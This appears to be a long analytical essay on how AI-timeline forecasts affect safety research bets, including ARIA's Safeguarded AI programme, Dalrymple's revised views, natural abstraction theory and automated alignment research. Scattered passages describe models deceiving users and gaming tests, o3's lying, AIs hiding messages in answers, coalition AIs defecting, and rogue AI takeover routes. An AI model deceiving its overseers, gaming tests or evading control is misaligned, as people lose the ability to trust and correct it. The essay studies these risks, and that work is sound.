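Neither side wants an agreement in the first row, but in the other two, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Most of the improvement comes from the shorter wait, since cutting T from 30 years to 10 alone, with a still at 3%, would raise the value kept to 61%. The boundaries between these outcomes depend on an assumed risk of accidents, but they explain why Dalrymple wanted experts to believe the work could take less than 15 years.

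davidad's roadmap from 2023 called for AI companies to commit to the plan by 2028 at the latest and for an international consortium by 2029. Turan, Collins and colleagues, in a separate 2023 roadmap that davidad helped write, warned that without shared commitments some companies might find the extra work too burdensome and choose a riskier path. No agreement among the leading companies in late 2026 would make them wait for verification.

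### Proof-writing has advanced fastest

In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a test drawn from a large mathematical library, and in 2022 one from Meta proved 82.6%. Tegmark and Omohundro used these results to argue that AI would soon automate verification. They added that dividing a proof into parts can make the search vastly easier. A search with two options at each of 40 steps has about a trillion possible sequences, while two separate 20-step searches have about two million in total.

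They were right to expect rapid progress. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that OpenAI had posted a model's solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). In November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The disproof passed Lean, a widely used proof checker.

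Software is a natural next use because its behaviour is already defined in symbols. In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The effort of writing such proofs has historically grown too fast as systems get larger, but AI could change that.

Verifying a neural network that controls a physical system is harder, and a direct proof may not be feasible. AI can instead look for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that guarantees the desired property and is much easier to check than to find. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero when the system is in its intended state and positive everywhere else. If it always falls as the system moves, the system can't drift away from that state, so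 a checker only has to confirm these properties.

Better proof-writing removes only one of the plan's doubts. If the three hypotheses were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 12.5%. Knowing that the model-checking hypothesis was true would raise that to 25%. Better proof-writing also isn't enough to open the window, which opens only when AI can help with every step. If AI could write the proofs in 2026 but not the world model until 2030, the project would have to start in 2030, as in the second row of the table of dates.

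The steps also differ in how far people must trust the AI. A checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, but it accepts a valid proof based on a misleading world model. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will matter most for the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine these most carefully. Current models can be controlled well enough for much useful work, but not reliably, and Ammann lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

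### Whether a proof can say anything about the real world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that matter involve the physical world. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could show that the software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

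Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed starting measurements of the body, which nobody can take. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a true statement can mislead people in the wrong context and nobody knows in advance who will read it.

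One commenter objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the proposals contain. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which might require only a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to recognise them. The objection is a fair defence of that modest proposal. In the same paper, however, they also imagine an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, and Dickson's criticism fully applies to that.

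Omohundro's main reply, in the comments on Dickson's article, is that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. For example, nobody can predict exactly where a person will walk, but a designer can make the robot arm stop early enough that it doesn't matter. Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life. Another commenter answered that physicists can't use those laws alone to work out how water freezes under pressure, and that engineers rely on measurements and generous safety margins instead. The design argument is stronger because it doesn't require calculating everyday events from fundamental physics.

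Good design protects a system more easily than it protects everything around that system. A third commenter, who strongly supports proofs about software, gave the example of a program that sends a series of innocent-looking requests and happens to trigger an unknown bug in a distant database. A proof that the program does what its owner wants would not rule this out. A proof that it causes no harm anywhere would require describing every other system it might affect. This would be even harder for effects on people and other living things, which are far less predictable than software, which computers can reproduce exactly.

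Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI could carry out a complicated plan to take over only if the world were predictable enough, in which case people could build accurate models too. This last step is the weakest, because an attacker needs to predict the world along only one route to success, while the defenders need a model that covers every route.

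A commenter asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that an AGI would always act safely, and he answered that his focus was on protecting infrastructure. The commenter replied that a hostile AGI could build its own chips and factories somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem and thought the years before all AI ran on verified infrastructure would be the most dangerous. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, welcomes AI-built verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. The speaker also thinks a world that used only such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

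Dickson also predicted that AI would not greatly improve the formal models until it was too late. Progress in mathematics since then gives less reason to doubt that AI can help with formal work, but disproving the Hirsch conjecture does not require a formal model of a city or an immune system. The most useful new evidence would be a small working example of the whole plan. Looking back after about two years, one of the explanation's authors called the lack of any prototype the biggest concern and judged that the plan would probably not be ready in time. Another reviewer suggested a robot factory as a minimum test of usefulness and did not expect that anyone could prove one safe.

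A supporter who thinks AI could build the world model in three years should care a great deal whether the window will last two years or six. If Dickson's objections are right, the ambitious plan would be unachievable in either case, though verified software and hardware would still be worth having.

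## How faster AI progress changed the Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple's plan for formal verification became a publicly funded programme under the UK research agency ARIA, so when the forecasts behind it changed, the people in charge had to explain how they were using the money. ARIA looks for results that would be unlikely without its help, and it lists the programme's budget as £59 million on its Safeguarded AI page.

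Work began in mid-2024. ARIA planned to fund mathematical tools for modelling systems and checking proofs, specialised AI that could use those tools, and trials in physical settings. Dalrymple hoped that successful trials would also persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a verified gatekeeper.

### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work

Shortly before the deadline for teams to apply to build the specialised AI, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of them. He explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview that ARIA published in November 2025. The previous 12 months had brought four or five leading models, each more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, showed the same thing. He now expected AI companies to develop many of the capabilities he needed without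 ARIA's money. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once, and the chief executive agreed.

The decision depended on how much a dedicated team would add. In an invented example, the team has a 60% chance of building the necessary AI in time. If AI companies have a 20% chance of building it anyway, the team raises the overall chance by 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percentage points. If the companies' chance is 90%, the team adds only 6 points. Faster AI progress made part of this project unnecessary, whereas in the earlier examples of emulation and genetic enhancement it leaves a project too little time.

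ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning to the verification tools, because faster AI progress had made them more useful. AI agents can now write software much faster than people can check it. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over the programme, notes in her May 2026 thesis that Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

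Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the free tools. A model can sometimes pass a set of tests by cheating, but a proof has to cover every case, so cheating is much harder. Training on proofs could make the next models better at verification, which would make the tools more useful.

This is a fairly clear case of a forecast determining where money goes. ARIA said that its belief in the programme's vision had not changed, and its explanation doesn't depend on alignment having become easier. The agency is also more likely to reverse course in this way than a researcher who has spent a career on one approach. ARIA (2026) describes using time limits to force programme directors to cut projects that aren't working.

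### From a gatekeeper to secure software

Dalrymple gave two reasons for choosing cybersecurity as a new application. First, he expected AI to change society sooner, so the programme needed results sooner, and developers get feedback much faster on information technology than on other systems. Second, he expected AI to carry out longer and more complex research projects by itself, and he wanted tools that people could use to oversee that work and that AI systems could extend.

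His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. A firewall is also much easier to specify than the safety of a whole power grid.

ARIA later cancelled its second round of funding for physical applications. On the programme's page, it explains that the original trials were supposed to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI to users than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, but it says rapid progress has proved this false. A safe way to use AI reduces the danger less if anyone can get the same capabilities without it.

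According to Ammann's thesis, a second cause was that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Plan in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | Help people control physical systems safely | More money and a wider scope, including software, hardware and scientific models |
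| Specialised AI | £18 million for machine learning | None, because general models should be good enough |
| Applications | Physical systems such as electricity grids | Cybersecurity first, with richer physical systems later |
| Wider aim | International agreement to use gatekeepers | Greater resilience to attacks and failures |

Much of the original mathematics remains, and a controller with a verified backup is still among the possible applications. The first physical projects will run to completion, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Under a new funding call, open until July 2026, some teams would build and verify security-critical components and others would attack such systems. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

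This is a different bet for a pessimist, because the original plan was supposed to prevent anyone from deploying an uncontrollable system, while the new one would limit some of the damage. A verified firewall could stop a rogue AI from breaking into a water system through a software flaw, but it wouldn't stop a company from building that AI. The new plan would also be useful against human hackers, even if rogue AI never appeared.

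### Why Dalrymple gave up on the original goal

In a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple recalled estimating in 2022 that his plan would take five to ten years. The AI researcher Connor Leahy thought it would take 30 to 60. Dalrymple's estimate implied completion between 2027 and 2032, and it has held up so far, as he still expects the programme to have useful tools by the end of 2027, as planned. But the deadline has changed, and he now thinks the full method would have to be ready already to prevent the deployment of extremely dangerous superintelligence.

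He also lost confidence that anyone would agree to wait. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, an early 2026 dialogue with an interviewer called Vals, he said he had strongly favoured international governance in 2023 and had spoken in favour of it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. Since then, political interest in AI safety had fallen sharply, openly available models had improved, and China had got closer to producing its own advanced chips, so he no longer thought governments could prevent dangerous AI from spreading.

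China depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML to make the most advanced chips, and Dalrymple cited a Reuters report from late 2025 about a huge Chinese effort to replace them. If Chinese leaders think the effort may succeed, they have less reason to accept a slowdown that would preserve their disadvantage, even if the effort later fails. Dalrymple still thinks the United States and China could agree to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from the public, because each could do that and continue racing.

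Dalrymple believes verification would still work technically if everyone cooperated. He would keep a superintelligence in a secure container and give it only problems with a single best answer. For example, people might ask it to design a face mask and give it about 50 ranked criteria, including many tiebreakers, so that only one design could win. The AI would then have no room to hide a message or a trap in its answer. He estimates such problems account for 5–12% of the economy. Limiting AI to them would leave most of its economic value unused, which gives companies and governments a strong reason to defect.

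### His departure from pessimism

Dalrymple no longer directs the programme. He became its technical adviser, and in April 2026 he started his own alignment initiative, according to a correction to Your Undivided Attention's *Have we trained AI to lie to itself and to us*. Transformer reported that in January 2026 he cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. In a July interview, he put his chance of doom below 5%, down from 70-something percent in 2022.

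A shorter timeline alone should have made Dalrymple more worried, since his safety plan would no longer be ready in time. He became less worried because of how he thinks current models behave. He had been questioning new language models since GPT-2 to see whether they were becoming wise, and until 2025 he thought they weren't. Then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began to impress him. He thinks Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were steps backwards and that Fable 5 returned to the earlier trend.

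Part of Dalrymple's explanation comes from research on emergent misalignment, which found that a model trained to write insecure code may also start praising Hitler. He concludes that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so training on one kind of behaviour affects many others. Human writing starts a model slightly towards the good end, and training it with thoughtful judgements of its conduct can push it further that way. Rewarding it only for passing tests can push it the other way, because deception sometimes helps it pass. He blames this kind of training for what he calls the pathological lying of OpenAI's o3.

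His new approach, which he calls alignment with awakening, would train models on texts from the world's wisdom traditions and have them judge their own answers. He still expects rogue AI to appear, but hopes that well-behaved AIs will form a coalition strong enough to contain it. The verification tools, originally meant for people who couldn't trust AI, would instead help the trustworthy AIs in the coalition cooperate by letting them prove things to one another.

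Dalrymple says he disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. He describes Yudkowsky as believing that a superintelligence could pursue almost any goal, and that human values are worth passing on because they are ours. Dalrymple thinks human cultures have partly discovered what is really good, much as they discovered scientific facts. He also thinks cooperation and respect for diversity are the best way to succeed, so a sufficiently intelligent mind would adopt them. He hadn't discussed this with Yudkowsky for many years, so Yudkowsky might describe his own view differently.

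Moral realism alone can't explain why Dalrymple changed his mind. When he was young, he believed that very intelligent machines would also be wise. He began to worry after AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without any human games, beat an earlier version that had learned from them. This suggested that AI could become extremely capable without absorbing human values. Modern language models reassured him because they learn from human writing before they learn to pursue goals. A moral realist could still fear an AI trained like AlphaGo Zero, and accepting the evidence from emergent misalignment doesn't require moral realism.

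### The case against his optimism

Much of the dispute is about how Dalrymple reached his conclusion. In *Dialogue*, published in early 2026, he spoke with Gabriel Alfour, who works on projects to slow AI progress. Dalrymple said that talking to language models over the previous year had restored his confidence that there is a natural concept of goodness for them to learn, and that existing benchmarks don't measure it well. Alfour objected that people who spend that long with a model gradually adopt its associations and tastes, however intelligent they are. The models also adapt to the user, so they may give back a more persuasive version of what the user already believes.

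Dalrymple accepts much of this. He told Alfour that he would have stayed away from language models if protecting his own judgement had been his priority, and he recommends that some people avoid them. In the July interview, he said that listeners shouldn't fully adopt his view just because he is convinced of it, since he can't pass on the experiences that convinced him. This leaves everyone else with weak grounds for sharing his confidence.

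The two men also disagree about how to interpret bad behaviour by models. Alfour said that Claude Opus regularly deceived him in conversation and when writing code, and expected it to do terrible things if it had more power. Dalrymple agreed that models often deceive users but blamed the way companies train them to code. He thinks he can see a more truthful tendency underneath, which would grow stronger if models improved themselves with less human interference. He may be right, but his theory is hard to test because he can attribute good behaviour to the underlying tendency and bad behaviour to poor training. Alfour also warned that if a user challenges a model's lies until no more are visible, the remaining lies may just be too subtle to notice.

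One commenter on the dialogue pointed out that a model might also understand goodness without caring about it. Doing well in a philosophical conversation mainly shows that a model knows what a wise person would say. Dalrymple's argument from emergent misalignment is stronger on this point, because it draws on experiments in which good and bad behaviour spread from one task to another. But those experiments don't show that good behaviour will survive when a model becomes far more capable than people.

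Other researchers have doubts about that last step. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told Transformer that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody has yet had a chance to do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to stop working once models far exceed human ability. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have also been better aligned, but argues that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. A pessimist can therefore agree with Dalrymple about the trend and still think that trend will leave the world in danger.

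Ivan Vendrov, writing on LessWrong, saw two possible explanations for Dalrymple's change of mind. Either Claude models had fooled one of the people who best understood the risks, or technical alignment was nearly solved. A commenter doubted that Dalrymple could have enough evidence that current models' good qualities would last if developers changed how they build AI. Vendrov later wrote that he didn't expect conclusive evidence for either explanation, so alignment researchers can't stop working on the problem.

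A small amount of doubt makes a large difference here. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that Dalrymple is right and the danger is 5%, and a 20% chance that he is mistaken and the danger is still 70%, in line with his 2022 estimate. The overall probability of doom is then

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% = 18%

Dalrymple puts the chance of doom at 5%. Only about 1% comes from the possibility that he is wrong that AI tends towards wisdom. The rest comes from biological attacks, military AI, competition for farmland and war between powerful coalitions. The 1% is hard to reconcile with his warning that other people shouldn't rely on his evidence.

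Dalrymple's plan for a coalition also depends on AIs failing independently. In his example, each of 20 AIs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning against the group on a given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that 11 do so at once is negligible. If all 20 share a flaw that makes them fail together, the daily chance is still one in a thousand, or about 31% over a year. When the host raised this concern, Dalrymple answered that giving the AIs different instructions would probably be enough, and that using models from different companies would help further. He admitted that his strategy does not explain how the coalition would form.

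His definition of doom is also narrower than many pessimists', which makes his figure look more reassuring. He thinks people in biological bodies will inevitably lose power to AI within about a century, and he doesn't consider this necessarily bad. He separately gives a 20–30% chance to a somewhat dystopian concentration of power that falls short of catastrophe. Someone who counts permanent loss of human control as a disaster can't compare their estimate directly with his.

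### Which forecast changed which decision

ARIA moved the £18 million because AI models improved faster than Dalrymple expected. Otherwise, the programme would still have needed someone to build specialised AI, whatever happened to international agreements.

ARIA changed the goal because it no longer expected enough countries and companies to adopt a gatekeeper in time. Faster progress explains the change less well, since it could have been a reason to build a gatekeeper more urgently. The two causes overlap, because rapid progress also helped to spread dangerous capabilities. Dalrymple's optimism about models is part of why he is pessimistic about treaties. He says governments have less reason to accept a slowdown now that alignment seems to be going well, because each side fears its rival more than its own AI.

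Neither of those forecasts explains why he stopped being a pessimist about alignment. *How hard a problem is alignment* also describes a risk estimate that has fallen because of how language models behave, but it guesses that the work is only 10–20% done and that the field isn't on track to finish before superintelligence arrives. It therefore recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time. The arrival date still matters a great deal to someone who thinks most of the work remains, even if models have turned out better than expected.

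Ammann's position shows that people can support the redirected programme without sharing Dalrymple's optimism. She leaves open whether alignment methods will be reliable, and secure software would be useful either way.

Dalrymple's view of a halt still depends on whether he expects everyone to observe it. He told Vals that this would be an exceptionally dangerous time to pause, because openly available models were already close to dangerous capabilities and the world needed aligned AI to build defences. Yet in the July interview, he said that if he could set a policy for everyone, he would pause for about 12 years and use the time to reduce the risk to about 2%. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both would choose a long pause if everyone would observe it.

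## Long-horizon alignment theory, and the claim that the date does not matter

Dalrymple turned to formal verification in 2022, partly because he thought alignment theory was moving too slowly. Other researchers kept working on the theory, trying to understand what an agent is, what it means for a mind to have a goal and how minds divide the world into concepts. This work could take decades, but two of its defenders argue that AGI being near is no reason to abandon it. John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, thinks the date barely affects what an alignment researcher should do. Vladimir Nesov thinks AI could finish whatever work people leave undone.

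### A theory of natural concepts

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth wants to look inside a trained AI, find a concept that would make a good goal, and redirect the AI's own problem-solving towards it. This first requires knowing what a concept looks like inside a machine, and whether the machine's concepts match the ones people use. He therefore studies natural abstraction, the idea that some summaries fit the world so well that very different minds would all adopt them.

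His main example is a box of gas. Whenever two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their speeds grows, so after a short time nobody can predict what a particular molecule will do. The only facts about the starting state that still help to predict the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, so a person, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to describe it with those three numbers.

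Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have turned part of this into mathematics. They look for a summary, Λ, that meets two conditions. Anyone can work out Λ, at least roughly, from many separate parts of the system, just as a thermometer in any corner of the box gives about the same reading. And once someone knows Λ, one distant part reveals nothing further about another. For two distant parts X₁ and X₂, this second condition means

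P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A summary that meets both conditions, which they call a natural latent, captures everything that carries over from one part to another.

This helps to identify which quantities matter in a system, but it is little help in finding the laws that connect them or how a mind should store them. Researchers know even less about how a neural network learns to store such summaries. Wentworth says the theory needs another foothold and that he doesn't yet know what it will look like. He and Lorell earlier spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on the theory, and learned little from it. One commenter on the update doesn't expect a single answer, and compares asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. Another doubts that "love" or "humor" would be natural concepts for a mind built differently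 from a human one.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full time on the topic. *Agent foundations* reports that theorists in the wider field are still working out which mathematical objects to study, and find it awkward to be asked what experiments they plan. Any estimate of how long the theory will take is a guess, because nobody can count the ideas it still lacks in the way an engineer can at least estimate how many microscopes a brain scan needs.

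### Eighteen months to put an idea into practice

In 2022, Wentworth argued that researchers should keep looking for better alignment ideas until AGI is about 18 months away, then put the best available one into practice. He made the 18 months deliberately generous. He thought the job would probably take less than six months, and that when a competent software team needs more than 18, it has usually run into an unsolved research problem. By this argument, someone who expects AGI in 10 years and someone who expects it in 100 should both spend today looking for better ideas.

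He used a longer horizon for recruitment. An organisation can hire a brilliant young person who needs three to five years of study, or an experienced researcher who can contribute now but may not improve much, and the choice depends on whether AGI is more or less than about five years away. He treated policy the same way. He guessed that if someone bought up the chip companies to slow AI down, new ones would enter the market within about five years, so it would hardly matter whether AGI was 30 or 100 years away.

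Daniel Paleka, the reader who objected that dates correlate with the kind of AI that arrives first, argued that methods for interpreting today's models might fail completely on a different design. A researcher who works on those methods is therefore betting on an early arrival. Wentworth replied that most people who forecast dates would do more good by studying which design will come first. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, warned that such studies could show AI companies how to build that design. Paleka's objection applies least to Wentworth's own work, because Wentworth is looking for concepts that any mind would use.

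A commenter called sudo argued that some ideas, such as a definition of agency, may be very useful eventually but useless until researchers have spent years on them. Suppose project X produces one unit of useful progress a year, while project Y produces nothing for 20 years and then 100 units at once. If AGI arrives in 10 years and researchers spend the last 18 months on implementation, X has produced 8.5 units and Y none. If AGI arrives in 30 years, X has produced 28.5 and Y 100. So which project to join depends on whether AGI arrives in 10 years or 30.

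Wentworth called this a crux and said he mostly disagreed that good theory looks like Y. He expects the important progress to come from problems that block many approaches at once, so solving one immediately helps several kinds of work. For example, his study of abstraction grew out of questions about agency but might also help people interpret current models. He doubts that theory with no such uses along the way is on the right path. His own programme doesn't yet support this view very well, because its results are still mostly mathematical.

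The argument also assumed that AGI had no real chance of arriving within 18 months, which was easier to defend in 2022. Wentworth agreed that forecasts would matter if it did, and said most forecasters were very confident that AGI wouldn't arrive that soon. If the chance of AGI is a constant 5% per year, the chance within 18 months is about 7%, but at 20% per year it is 28%. Even in 2022, *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* accepted most of his premises but concluded that, because AGI might be as little as five years away, mentoring, and research that needs many hours of work in sequence, had already lost some of their expected value. People who now expect AGI before 2030 can use Wentworth's thresholds to argue that they should change what they do.

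### The same rule for slower bets

Wentworth granted that if implementation took five years, forecasts on that scale would matter to him. By the same rule, a bet that takes 20 years to put into practice makes 20-year forecasts matter. If AGI has a constant hazard and its median arrival is M years away, a bet that needs L years is ready in time with probability

2^(−L/M)

| What has to happen first | Years needed | Median 3 years | Median 10 years | Median 30 years | Median 100 years |
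|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers implement the best current idea | 1.5 | 71% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| A new researcher trains | 5 | 31% | 71% | 89% | 97% |
| Genetically enhanced children grow up | 20 | 1% | 25% | 63% | 87% |
| Those children grow up and solve alignment | 40 | 0.01% | 6% | 40% | 76% |

The first row supports Wentworth. Moving the median from 10 years to 100 raises the chance of being ready only from 90% to 99%, which would rarely change anyone's plans. In the third row, the same move raises the chance from 25% to 87%. Benson-Tilsen's project resembles recruiting a young researcher, but one who hasn't been born yet, so the forecasts that matter to him reach decades further ahead.

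Wentworth made his claim about alignment research, but he added that timelines usually matter to decisions only if they are very short. This second claim is too broad. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for junior political offices, which is worth more if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045 because the candidates have time to reach higher office. An AI safety community in China would also take a long time to build.

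### Leaving the work for AI to finish

Wentworth's argument offers little comfort to a theorist who expects AGI in two years, but Nesov's, from April 2025, is meant for that person. He accepts that people might need decades to make some theories practical without AI help. Before then, AI may become able to do alignment research, and somebody will have to tell it what to work on. People can ask it to pursue any direction they have already described clearly, but where they have described nothing, they have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what is worth studying. Even a few months of human work could therefore help if it makes a direction clearer. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since research on interpreting or containing current models is more likely to be useful in the short term anyway.

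Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who helped write the explanation of davidad's plan, replied that short timelines still make such work less useful, probably by a factor of ten. A half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but the time could have gone into testing current models or into policy. If the theory is wrong, passing it on might entrench the mistake. He also suspected that theorists liked the argument because it let them carry on as before.

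Segerie's tenfold reduction is a guess, but it is much smaller than the one in the simple model of a bet's value, where raising the yearly hazard from 5% to 20% made the invented 25-year bet more than 70 times less valuable. After a tenfold reduction, that bet would still be worth about half as much as the three-year bet. If Segerie's estimate is right, much of Nesov's argument still holds, although a theorist with a strong short-term option should choose that option.

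Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that AI agents will pursue a theory only if somebody in charge of them wants them to. He expected those in charge to be the leaders of AI companies, or agents to whom those leaders defer. If so, theorists should put more effort into making their work credible and gaining the credentials and contacts that would get them hired to supervise the agents. They should also postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier.

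Wentworth thought company leaders would matter much less, because several companies have nearly equal models, and if even one sells access, outside researchers can set an AI to work on whatever they like. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research. Ruthenis added that they might stop selling their best models once those models became very useful for cyberattacks, and that a 90-day lead would mean a much larger gap in ability if progress sped up. Later events partly support Ruthenis. Resolution, a large new nonprofit for alignment theory, launched in June 2026. Its founders expected that some of the most capable models would not be widely available for significant periods, and they planned to spend heavily on security so that AI companies would trust them with access.

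### What has to happen first

A theorist who relies on a handover no longer needs AGI to be far away. The value of preparing for one is roughly

c × a × g

where c is the chance that AI able to do the research arrives while people can still control it, a is the chance that somebody asks it to work on the theory, and g is how much the earlier human work then raises the chance of solving alignment. With invented values of 40%, 50% and 5 percentage points, the result is 1 percentage point. No date appears in the formula, but c is a forecast about the order of events, like the one that formal verification needs.

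The factor many pessimists doubt most is c. One commenter on Nesov's post argued that the AI a theorist would want as an assistant is misaligned, and that AI is becoming harder to correct as it grows more capable. Someone who agrees might put c at 2%, which reduces the result to 0.05 percentage points. Two people who agree on the date of AGI and the quality of the theory could therefore value the work very differently.

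AI may get better at capabilities work before it gets better at the conceptual research that alignment may depend on. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes conceptual research as research that experiments and formal methods can't easily evaluate. Developers train AI most effectively on tasks they can score, which include much of the work that makes AI more capable. Carlsmith takes some comfort that hard-to-evaluate work holds back other fields too, so companies have a commercial reason to make AI better at it. But he worries that the improvement might come only after AI has begun to improve itself quickly, when too little time is left or the models are more likely to be scheming.

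The other bets differ in how much of the work AI could take over. Davidad's verification plan already assumes that AI will do most of it. Brain emulation and genetic enhancement depend partly on the growth of neurons and children, which AI couldn't speed up. If AGI could quickly redo early work on emulation, as djbinder expects, having that work to hand over to AI would add little.

Slow measurements are an exception, because AI can't go back and start them earlier. A commenter on Nesov's post argued that the more data scientists collect now on the very slow processes of ageing, the easier it will be for AI to continue the research. The same reasoning applies to trials of adult intelligence enhancement. A supporter who expects a handover should start the slowest observations first and leave the analysis until later.

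### AI as a theorist in 2026

Nesov's argument depends on AI being able to do conceptual research, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, from 2024, a researcher reported that language models were helpful with programming but produced "garbage" on technical AI safety. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, a colleague of Lorell's wrote that Lorell now tries to hand a task to a model about once a day. According to the colleague, the models are good at finding known facts and writing code, and can occasionally combine known facts into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. On anything new they were "almost always useless", producing words that sounded relevant but made no sense together. A participant who was still testing the newer models Fable and Sol later reported clear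 improvements on the older tasks but had not yet reached a verdict on new theory.

That team's experience contrasts sharply with progress in mathematics. In August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten major open problems. The computation needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of a model already on sale, according to the announcement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Those problems were already precisely stated. The founders of Resolution suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. Wentworth's programme is short of that judgement. He could give an AI a theorem to prove, but he doesn't know what the next important theorem should say.

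Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, measure something closer to the theorist's job. Most of a model's score depends on how closely its ratings of 1,461 arguments, on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, match those of human experts. The rest comes from tests of logical consistency and of reasoning about decision theory. Because the experts don't fully agree, Cooper and colleagues put the highest realistic score at about 91. Claude Opus 5 reached 73.6 in August 2026, and scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. On the decision theory questions, Fable 5 was already right 98% of the time. These results favor Nesov, but the index tests whether a model can judge an argument or answer a question that a person has written, and doesn't yet test whether it can come up with a good argument, let alone a new concept.

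When success is easy to measure, AI already does useful alignment research without much human direction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method and testing it against public benchmarks. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of these problems. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven problems that the researchers tackled. The comparison favours the AI, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

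Chen and colleagues gave some agents a researcher's idea as a starting point and found that it didn't improve the agents' results. If that held for theory, it would weaken Nesov's argument, because there would be little reason to leave AI a list of promising directions. But all the agents had first read a survey of earlier research, so the experiment doesn't show that they could do without human work. They also had a score that showed when an idea was failing, which an agent working on the nature of goals would not have.

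Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why the missing score is dangerous even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. People might discover such a mistake only after deploying a dangerous AI. This is a particular problem for handing theory over to AI, because people would have to recognise correct answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. Wentworth draws a similar conclusion in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. He expects to give some work to AI if timelines are short, but he thinks human understanding will limit progress, so he plans to keep working on the foundations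 until very late.

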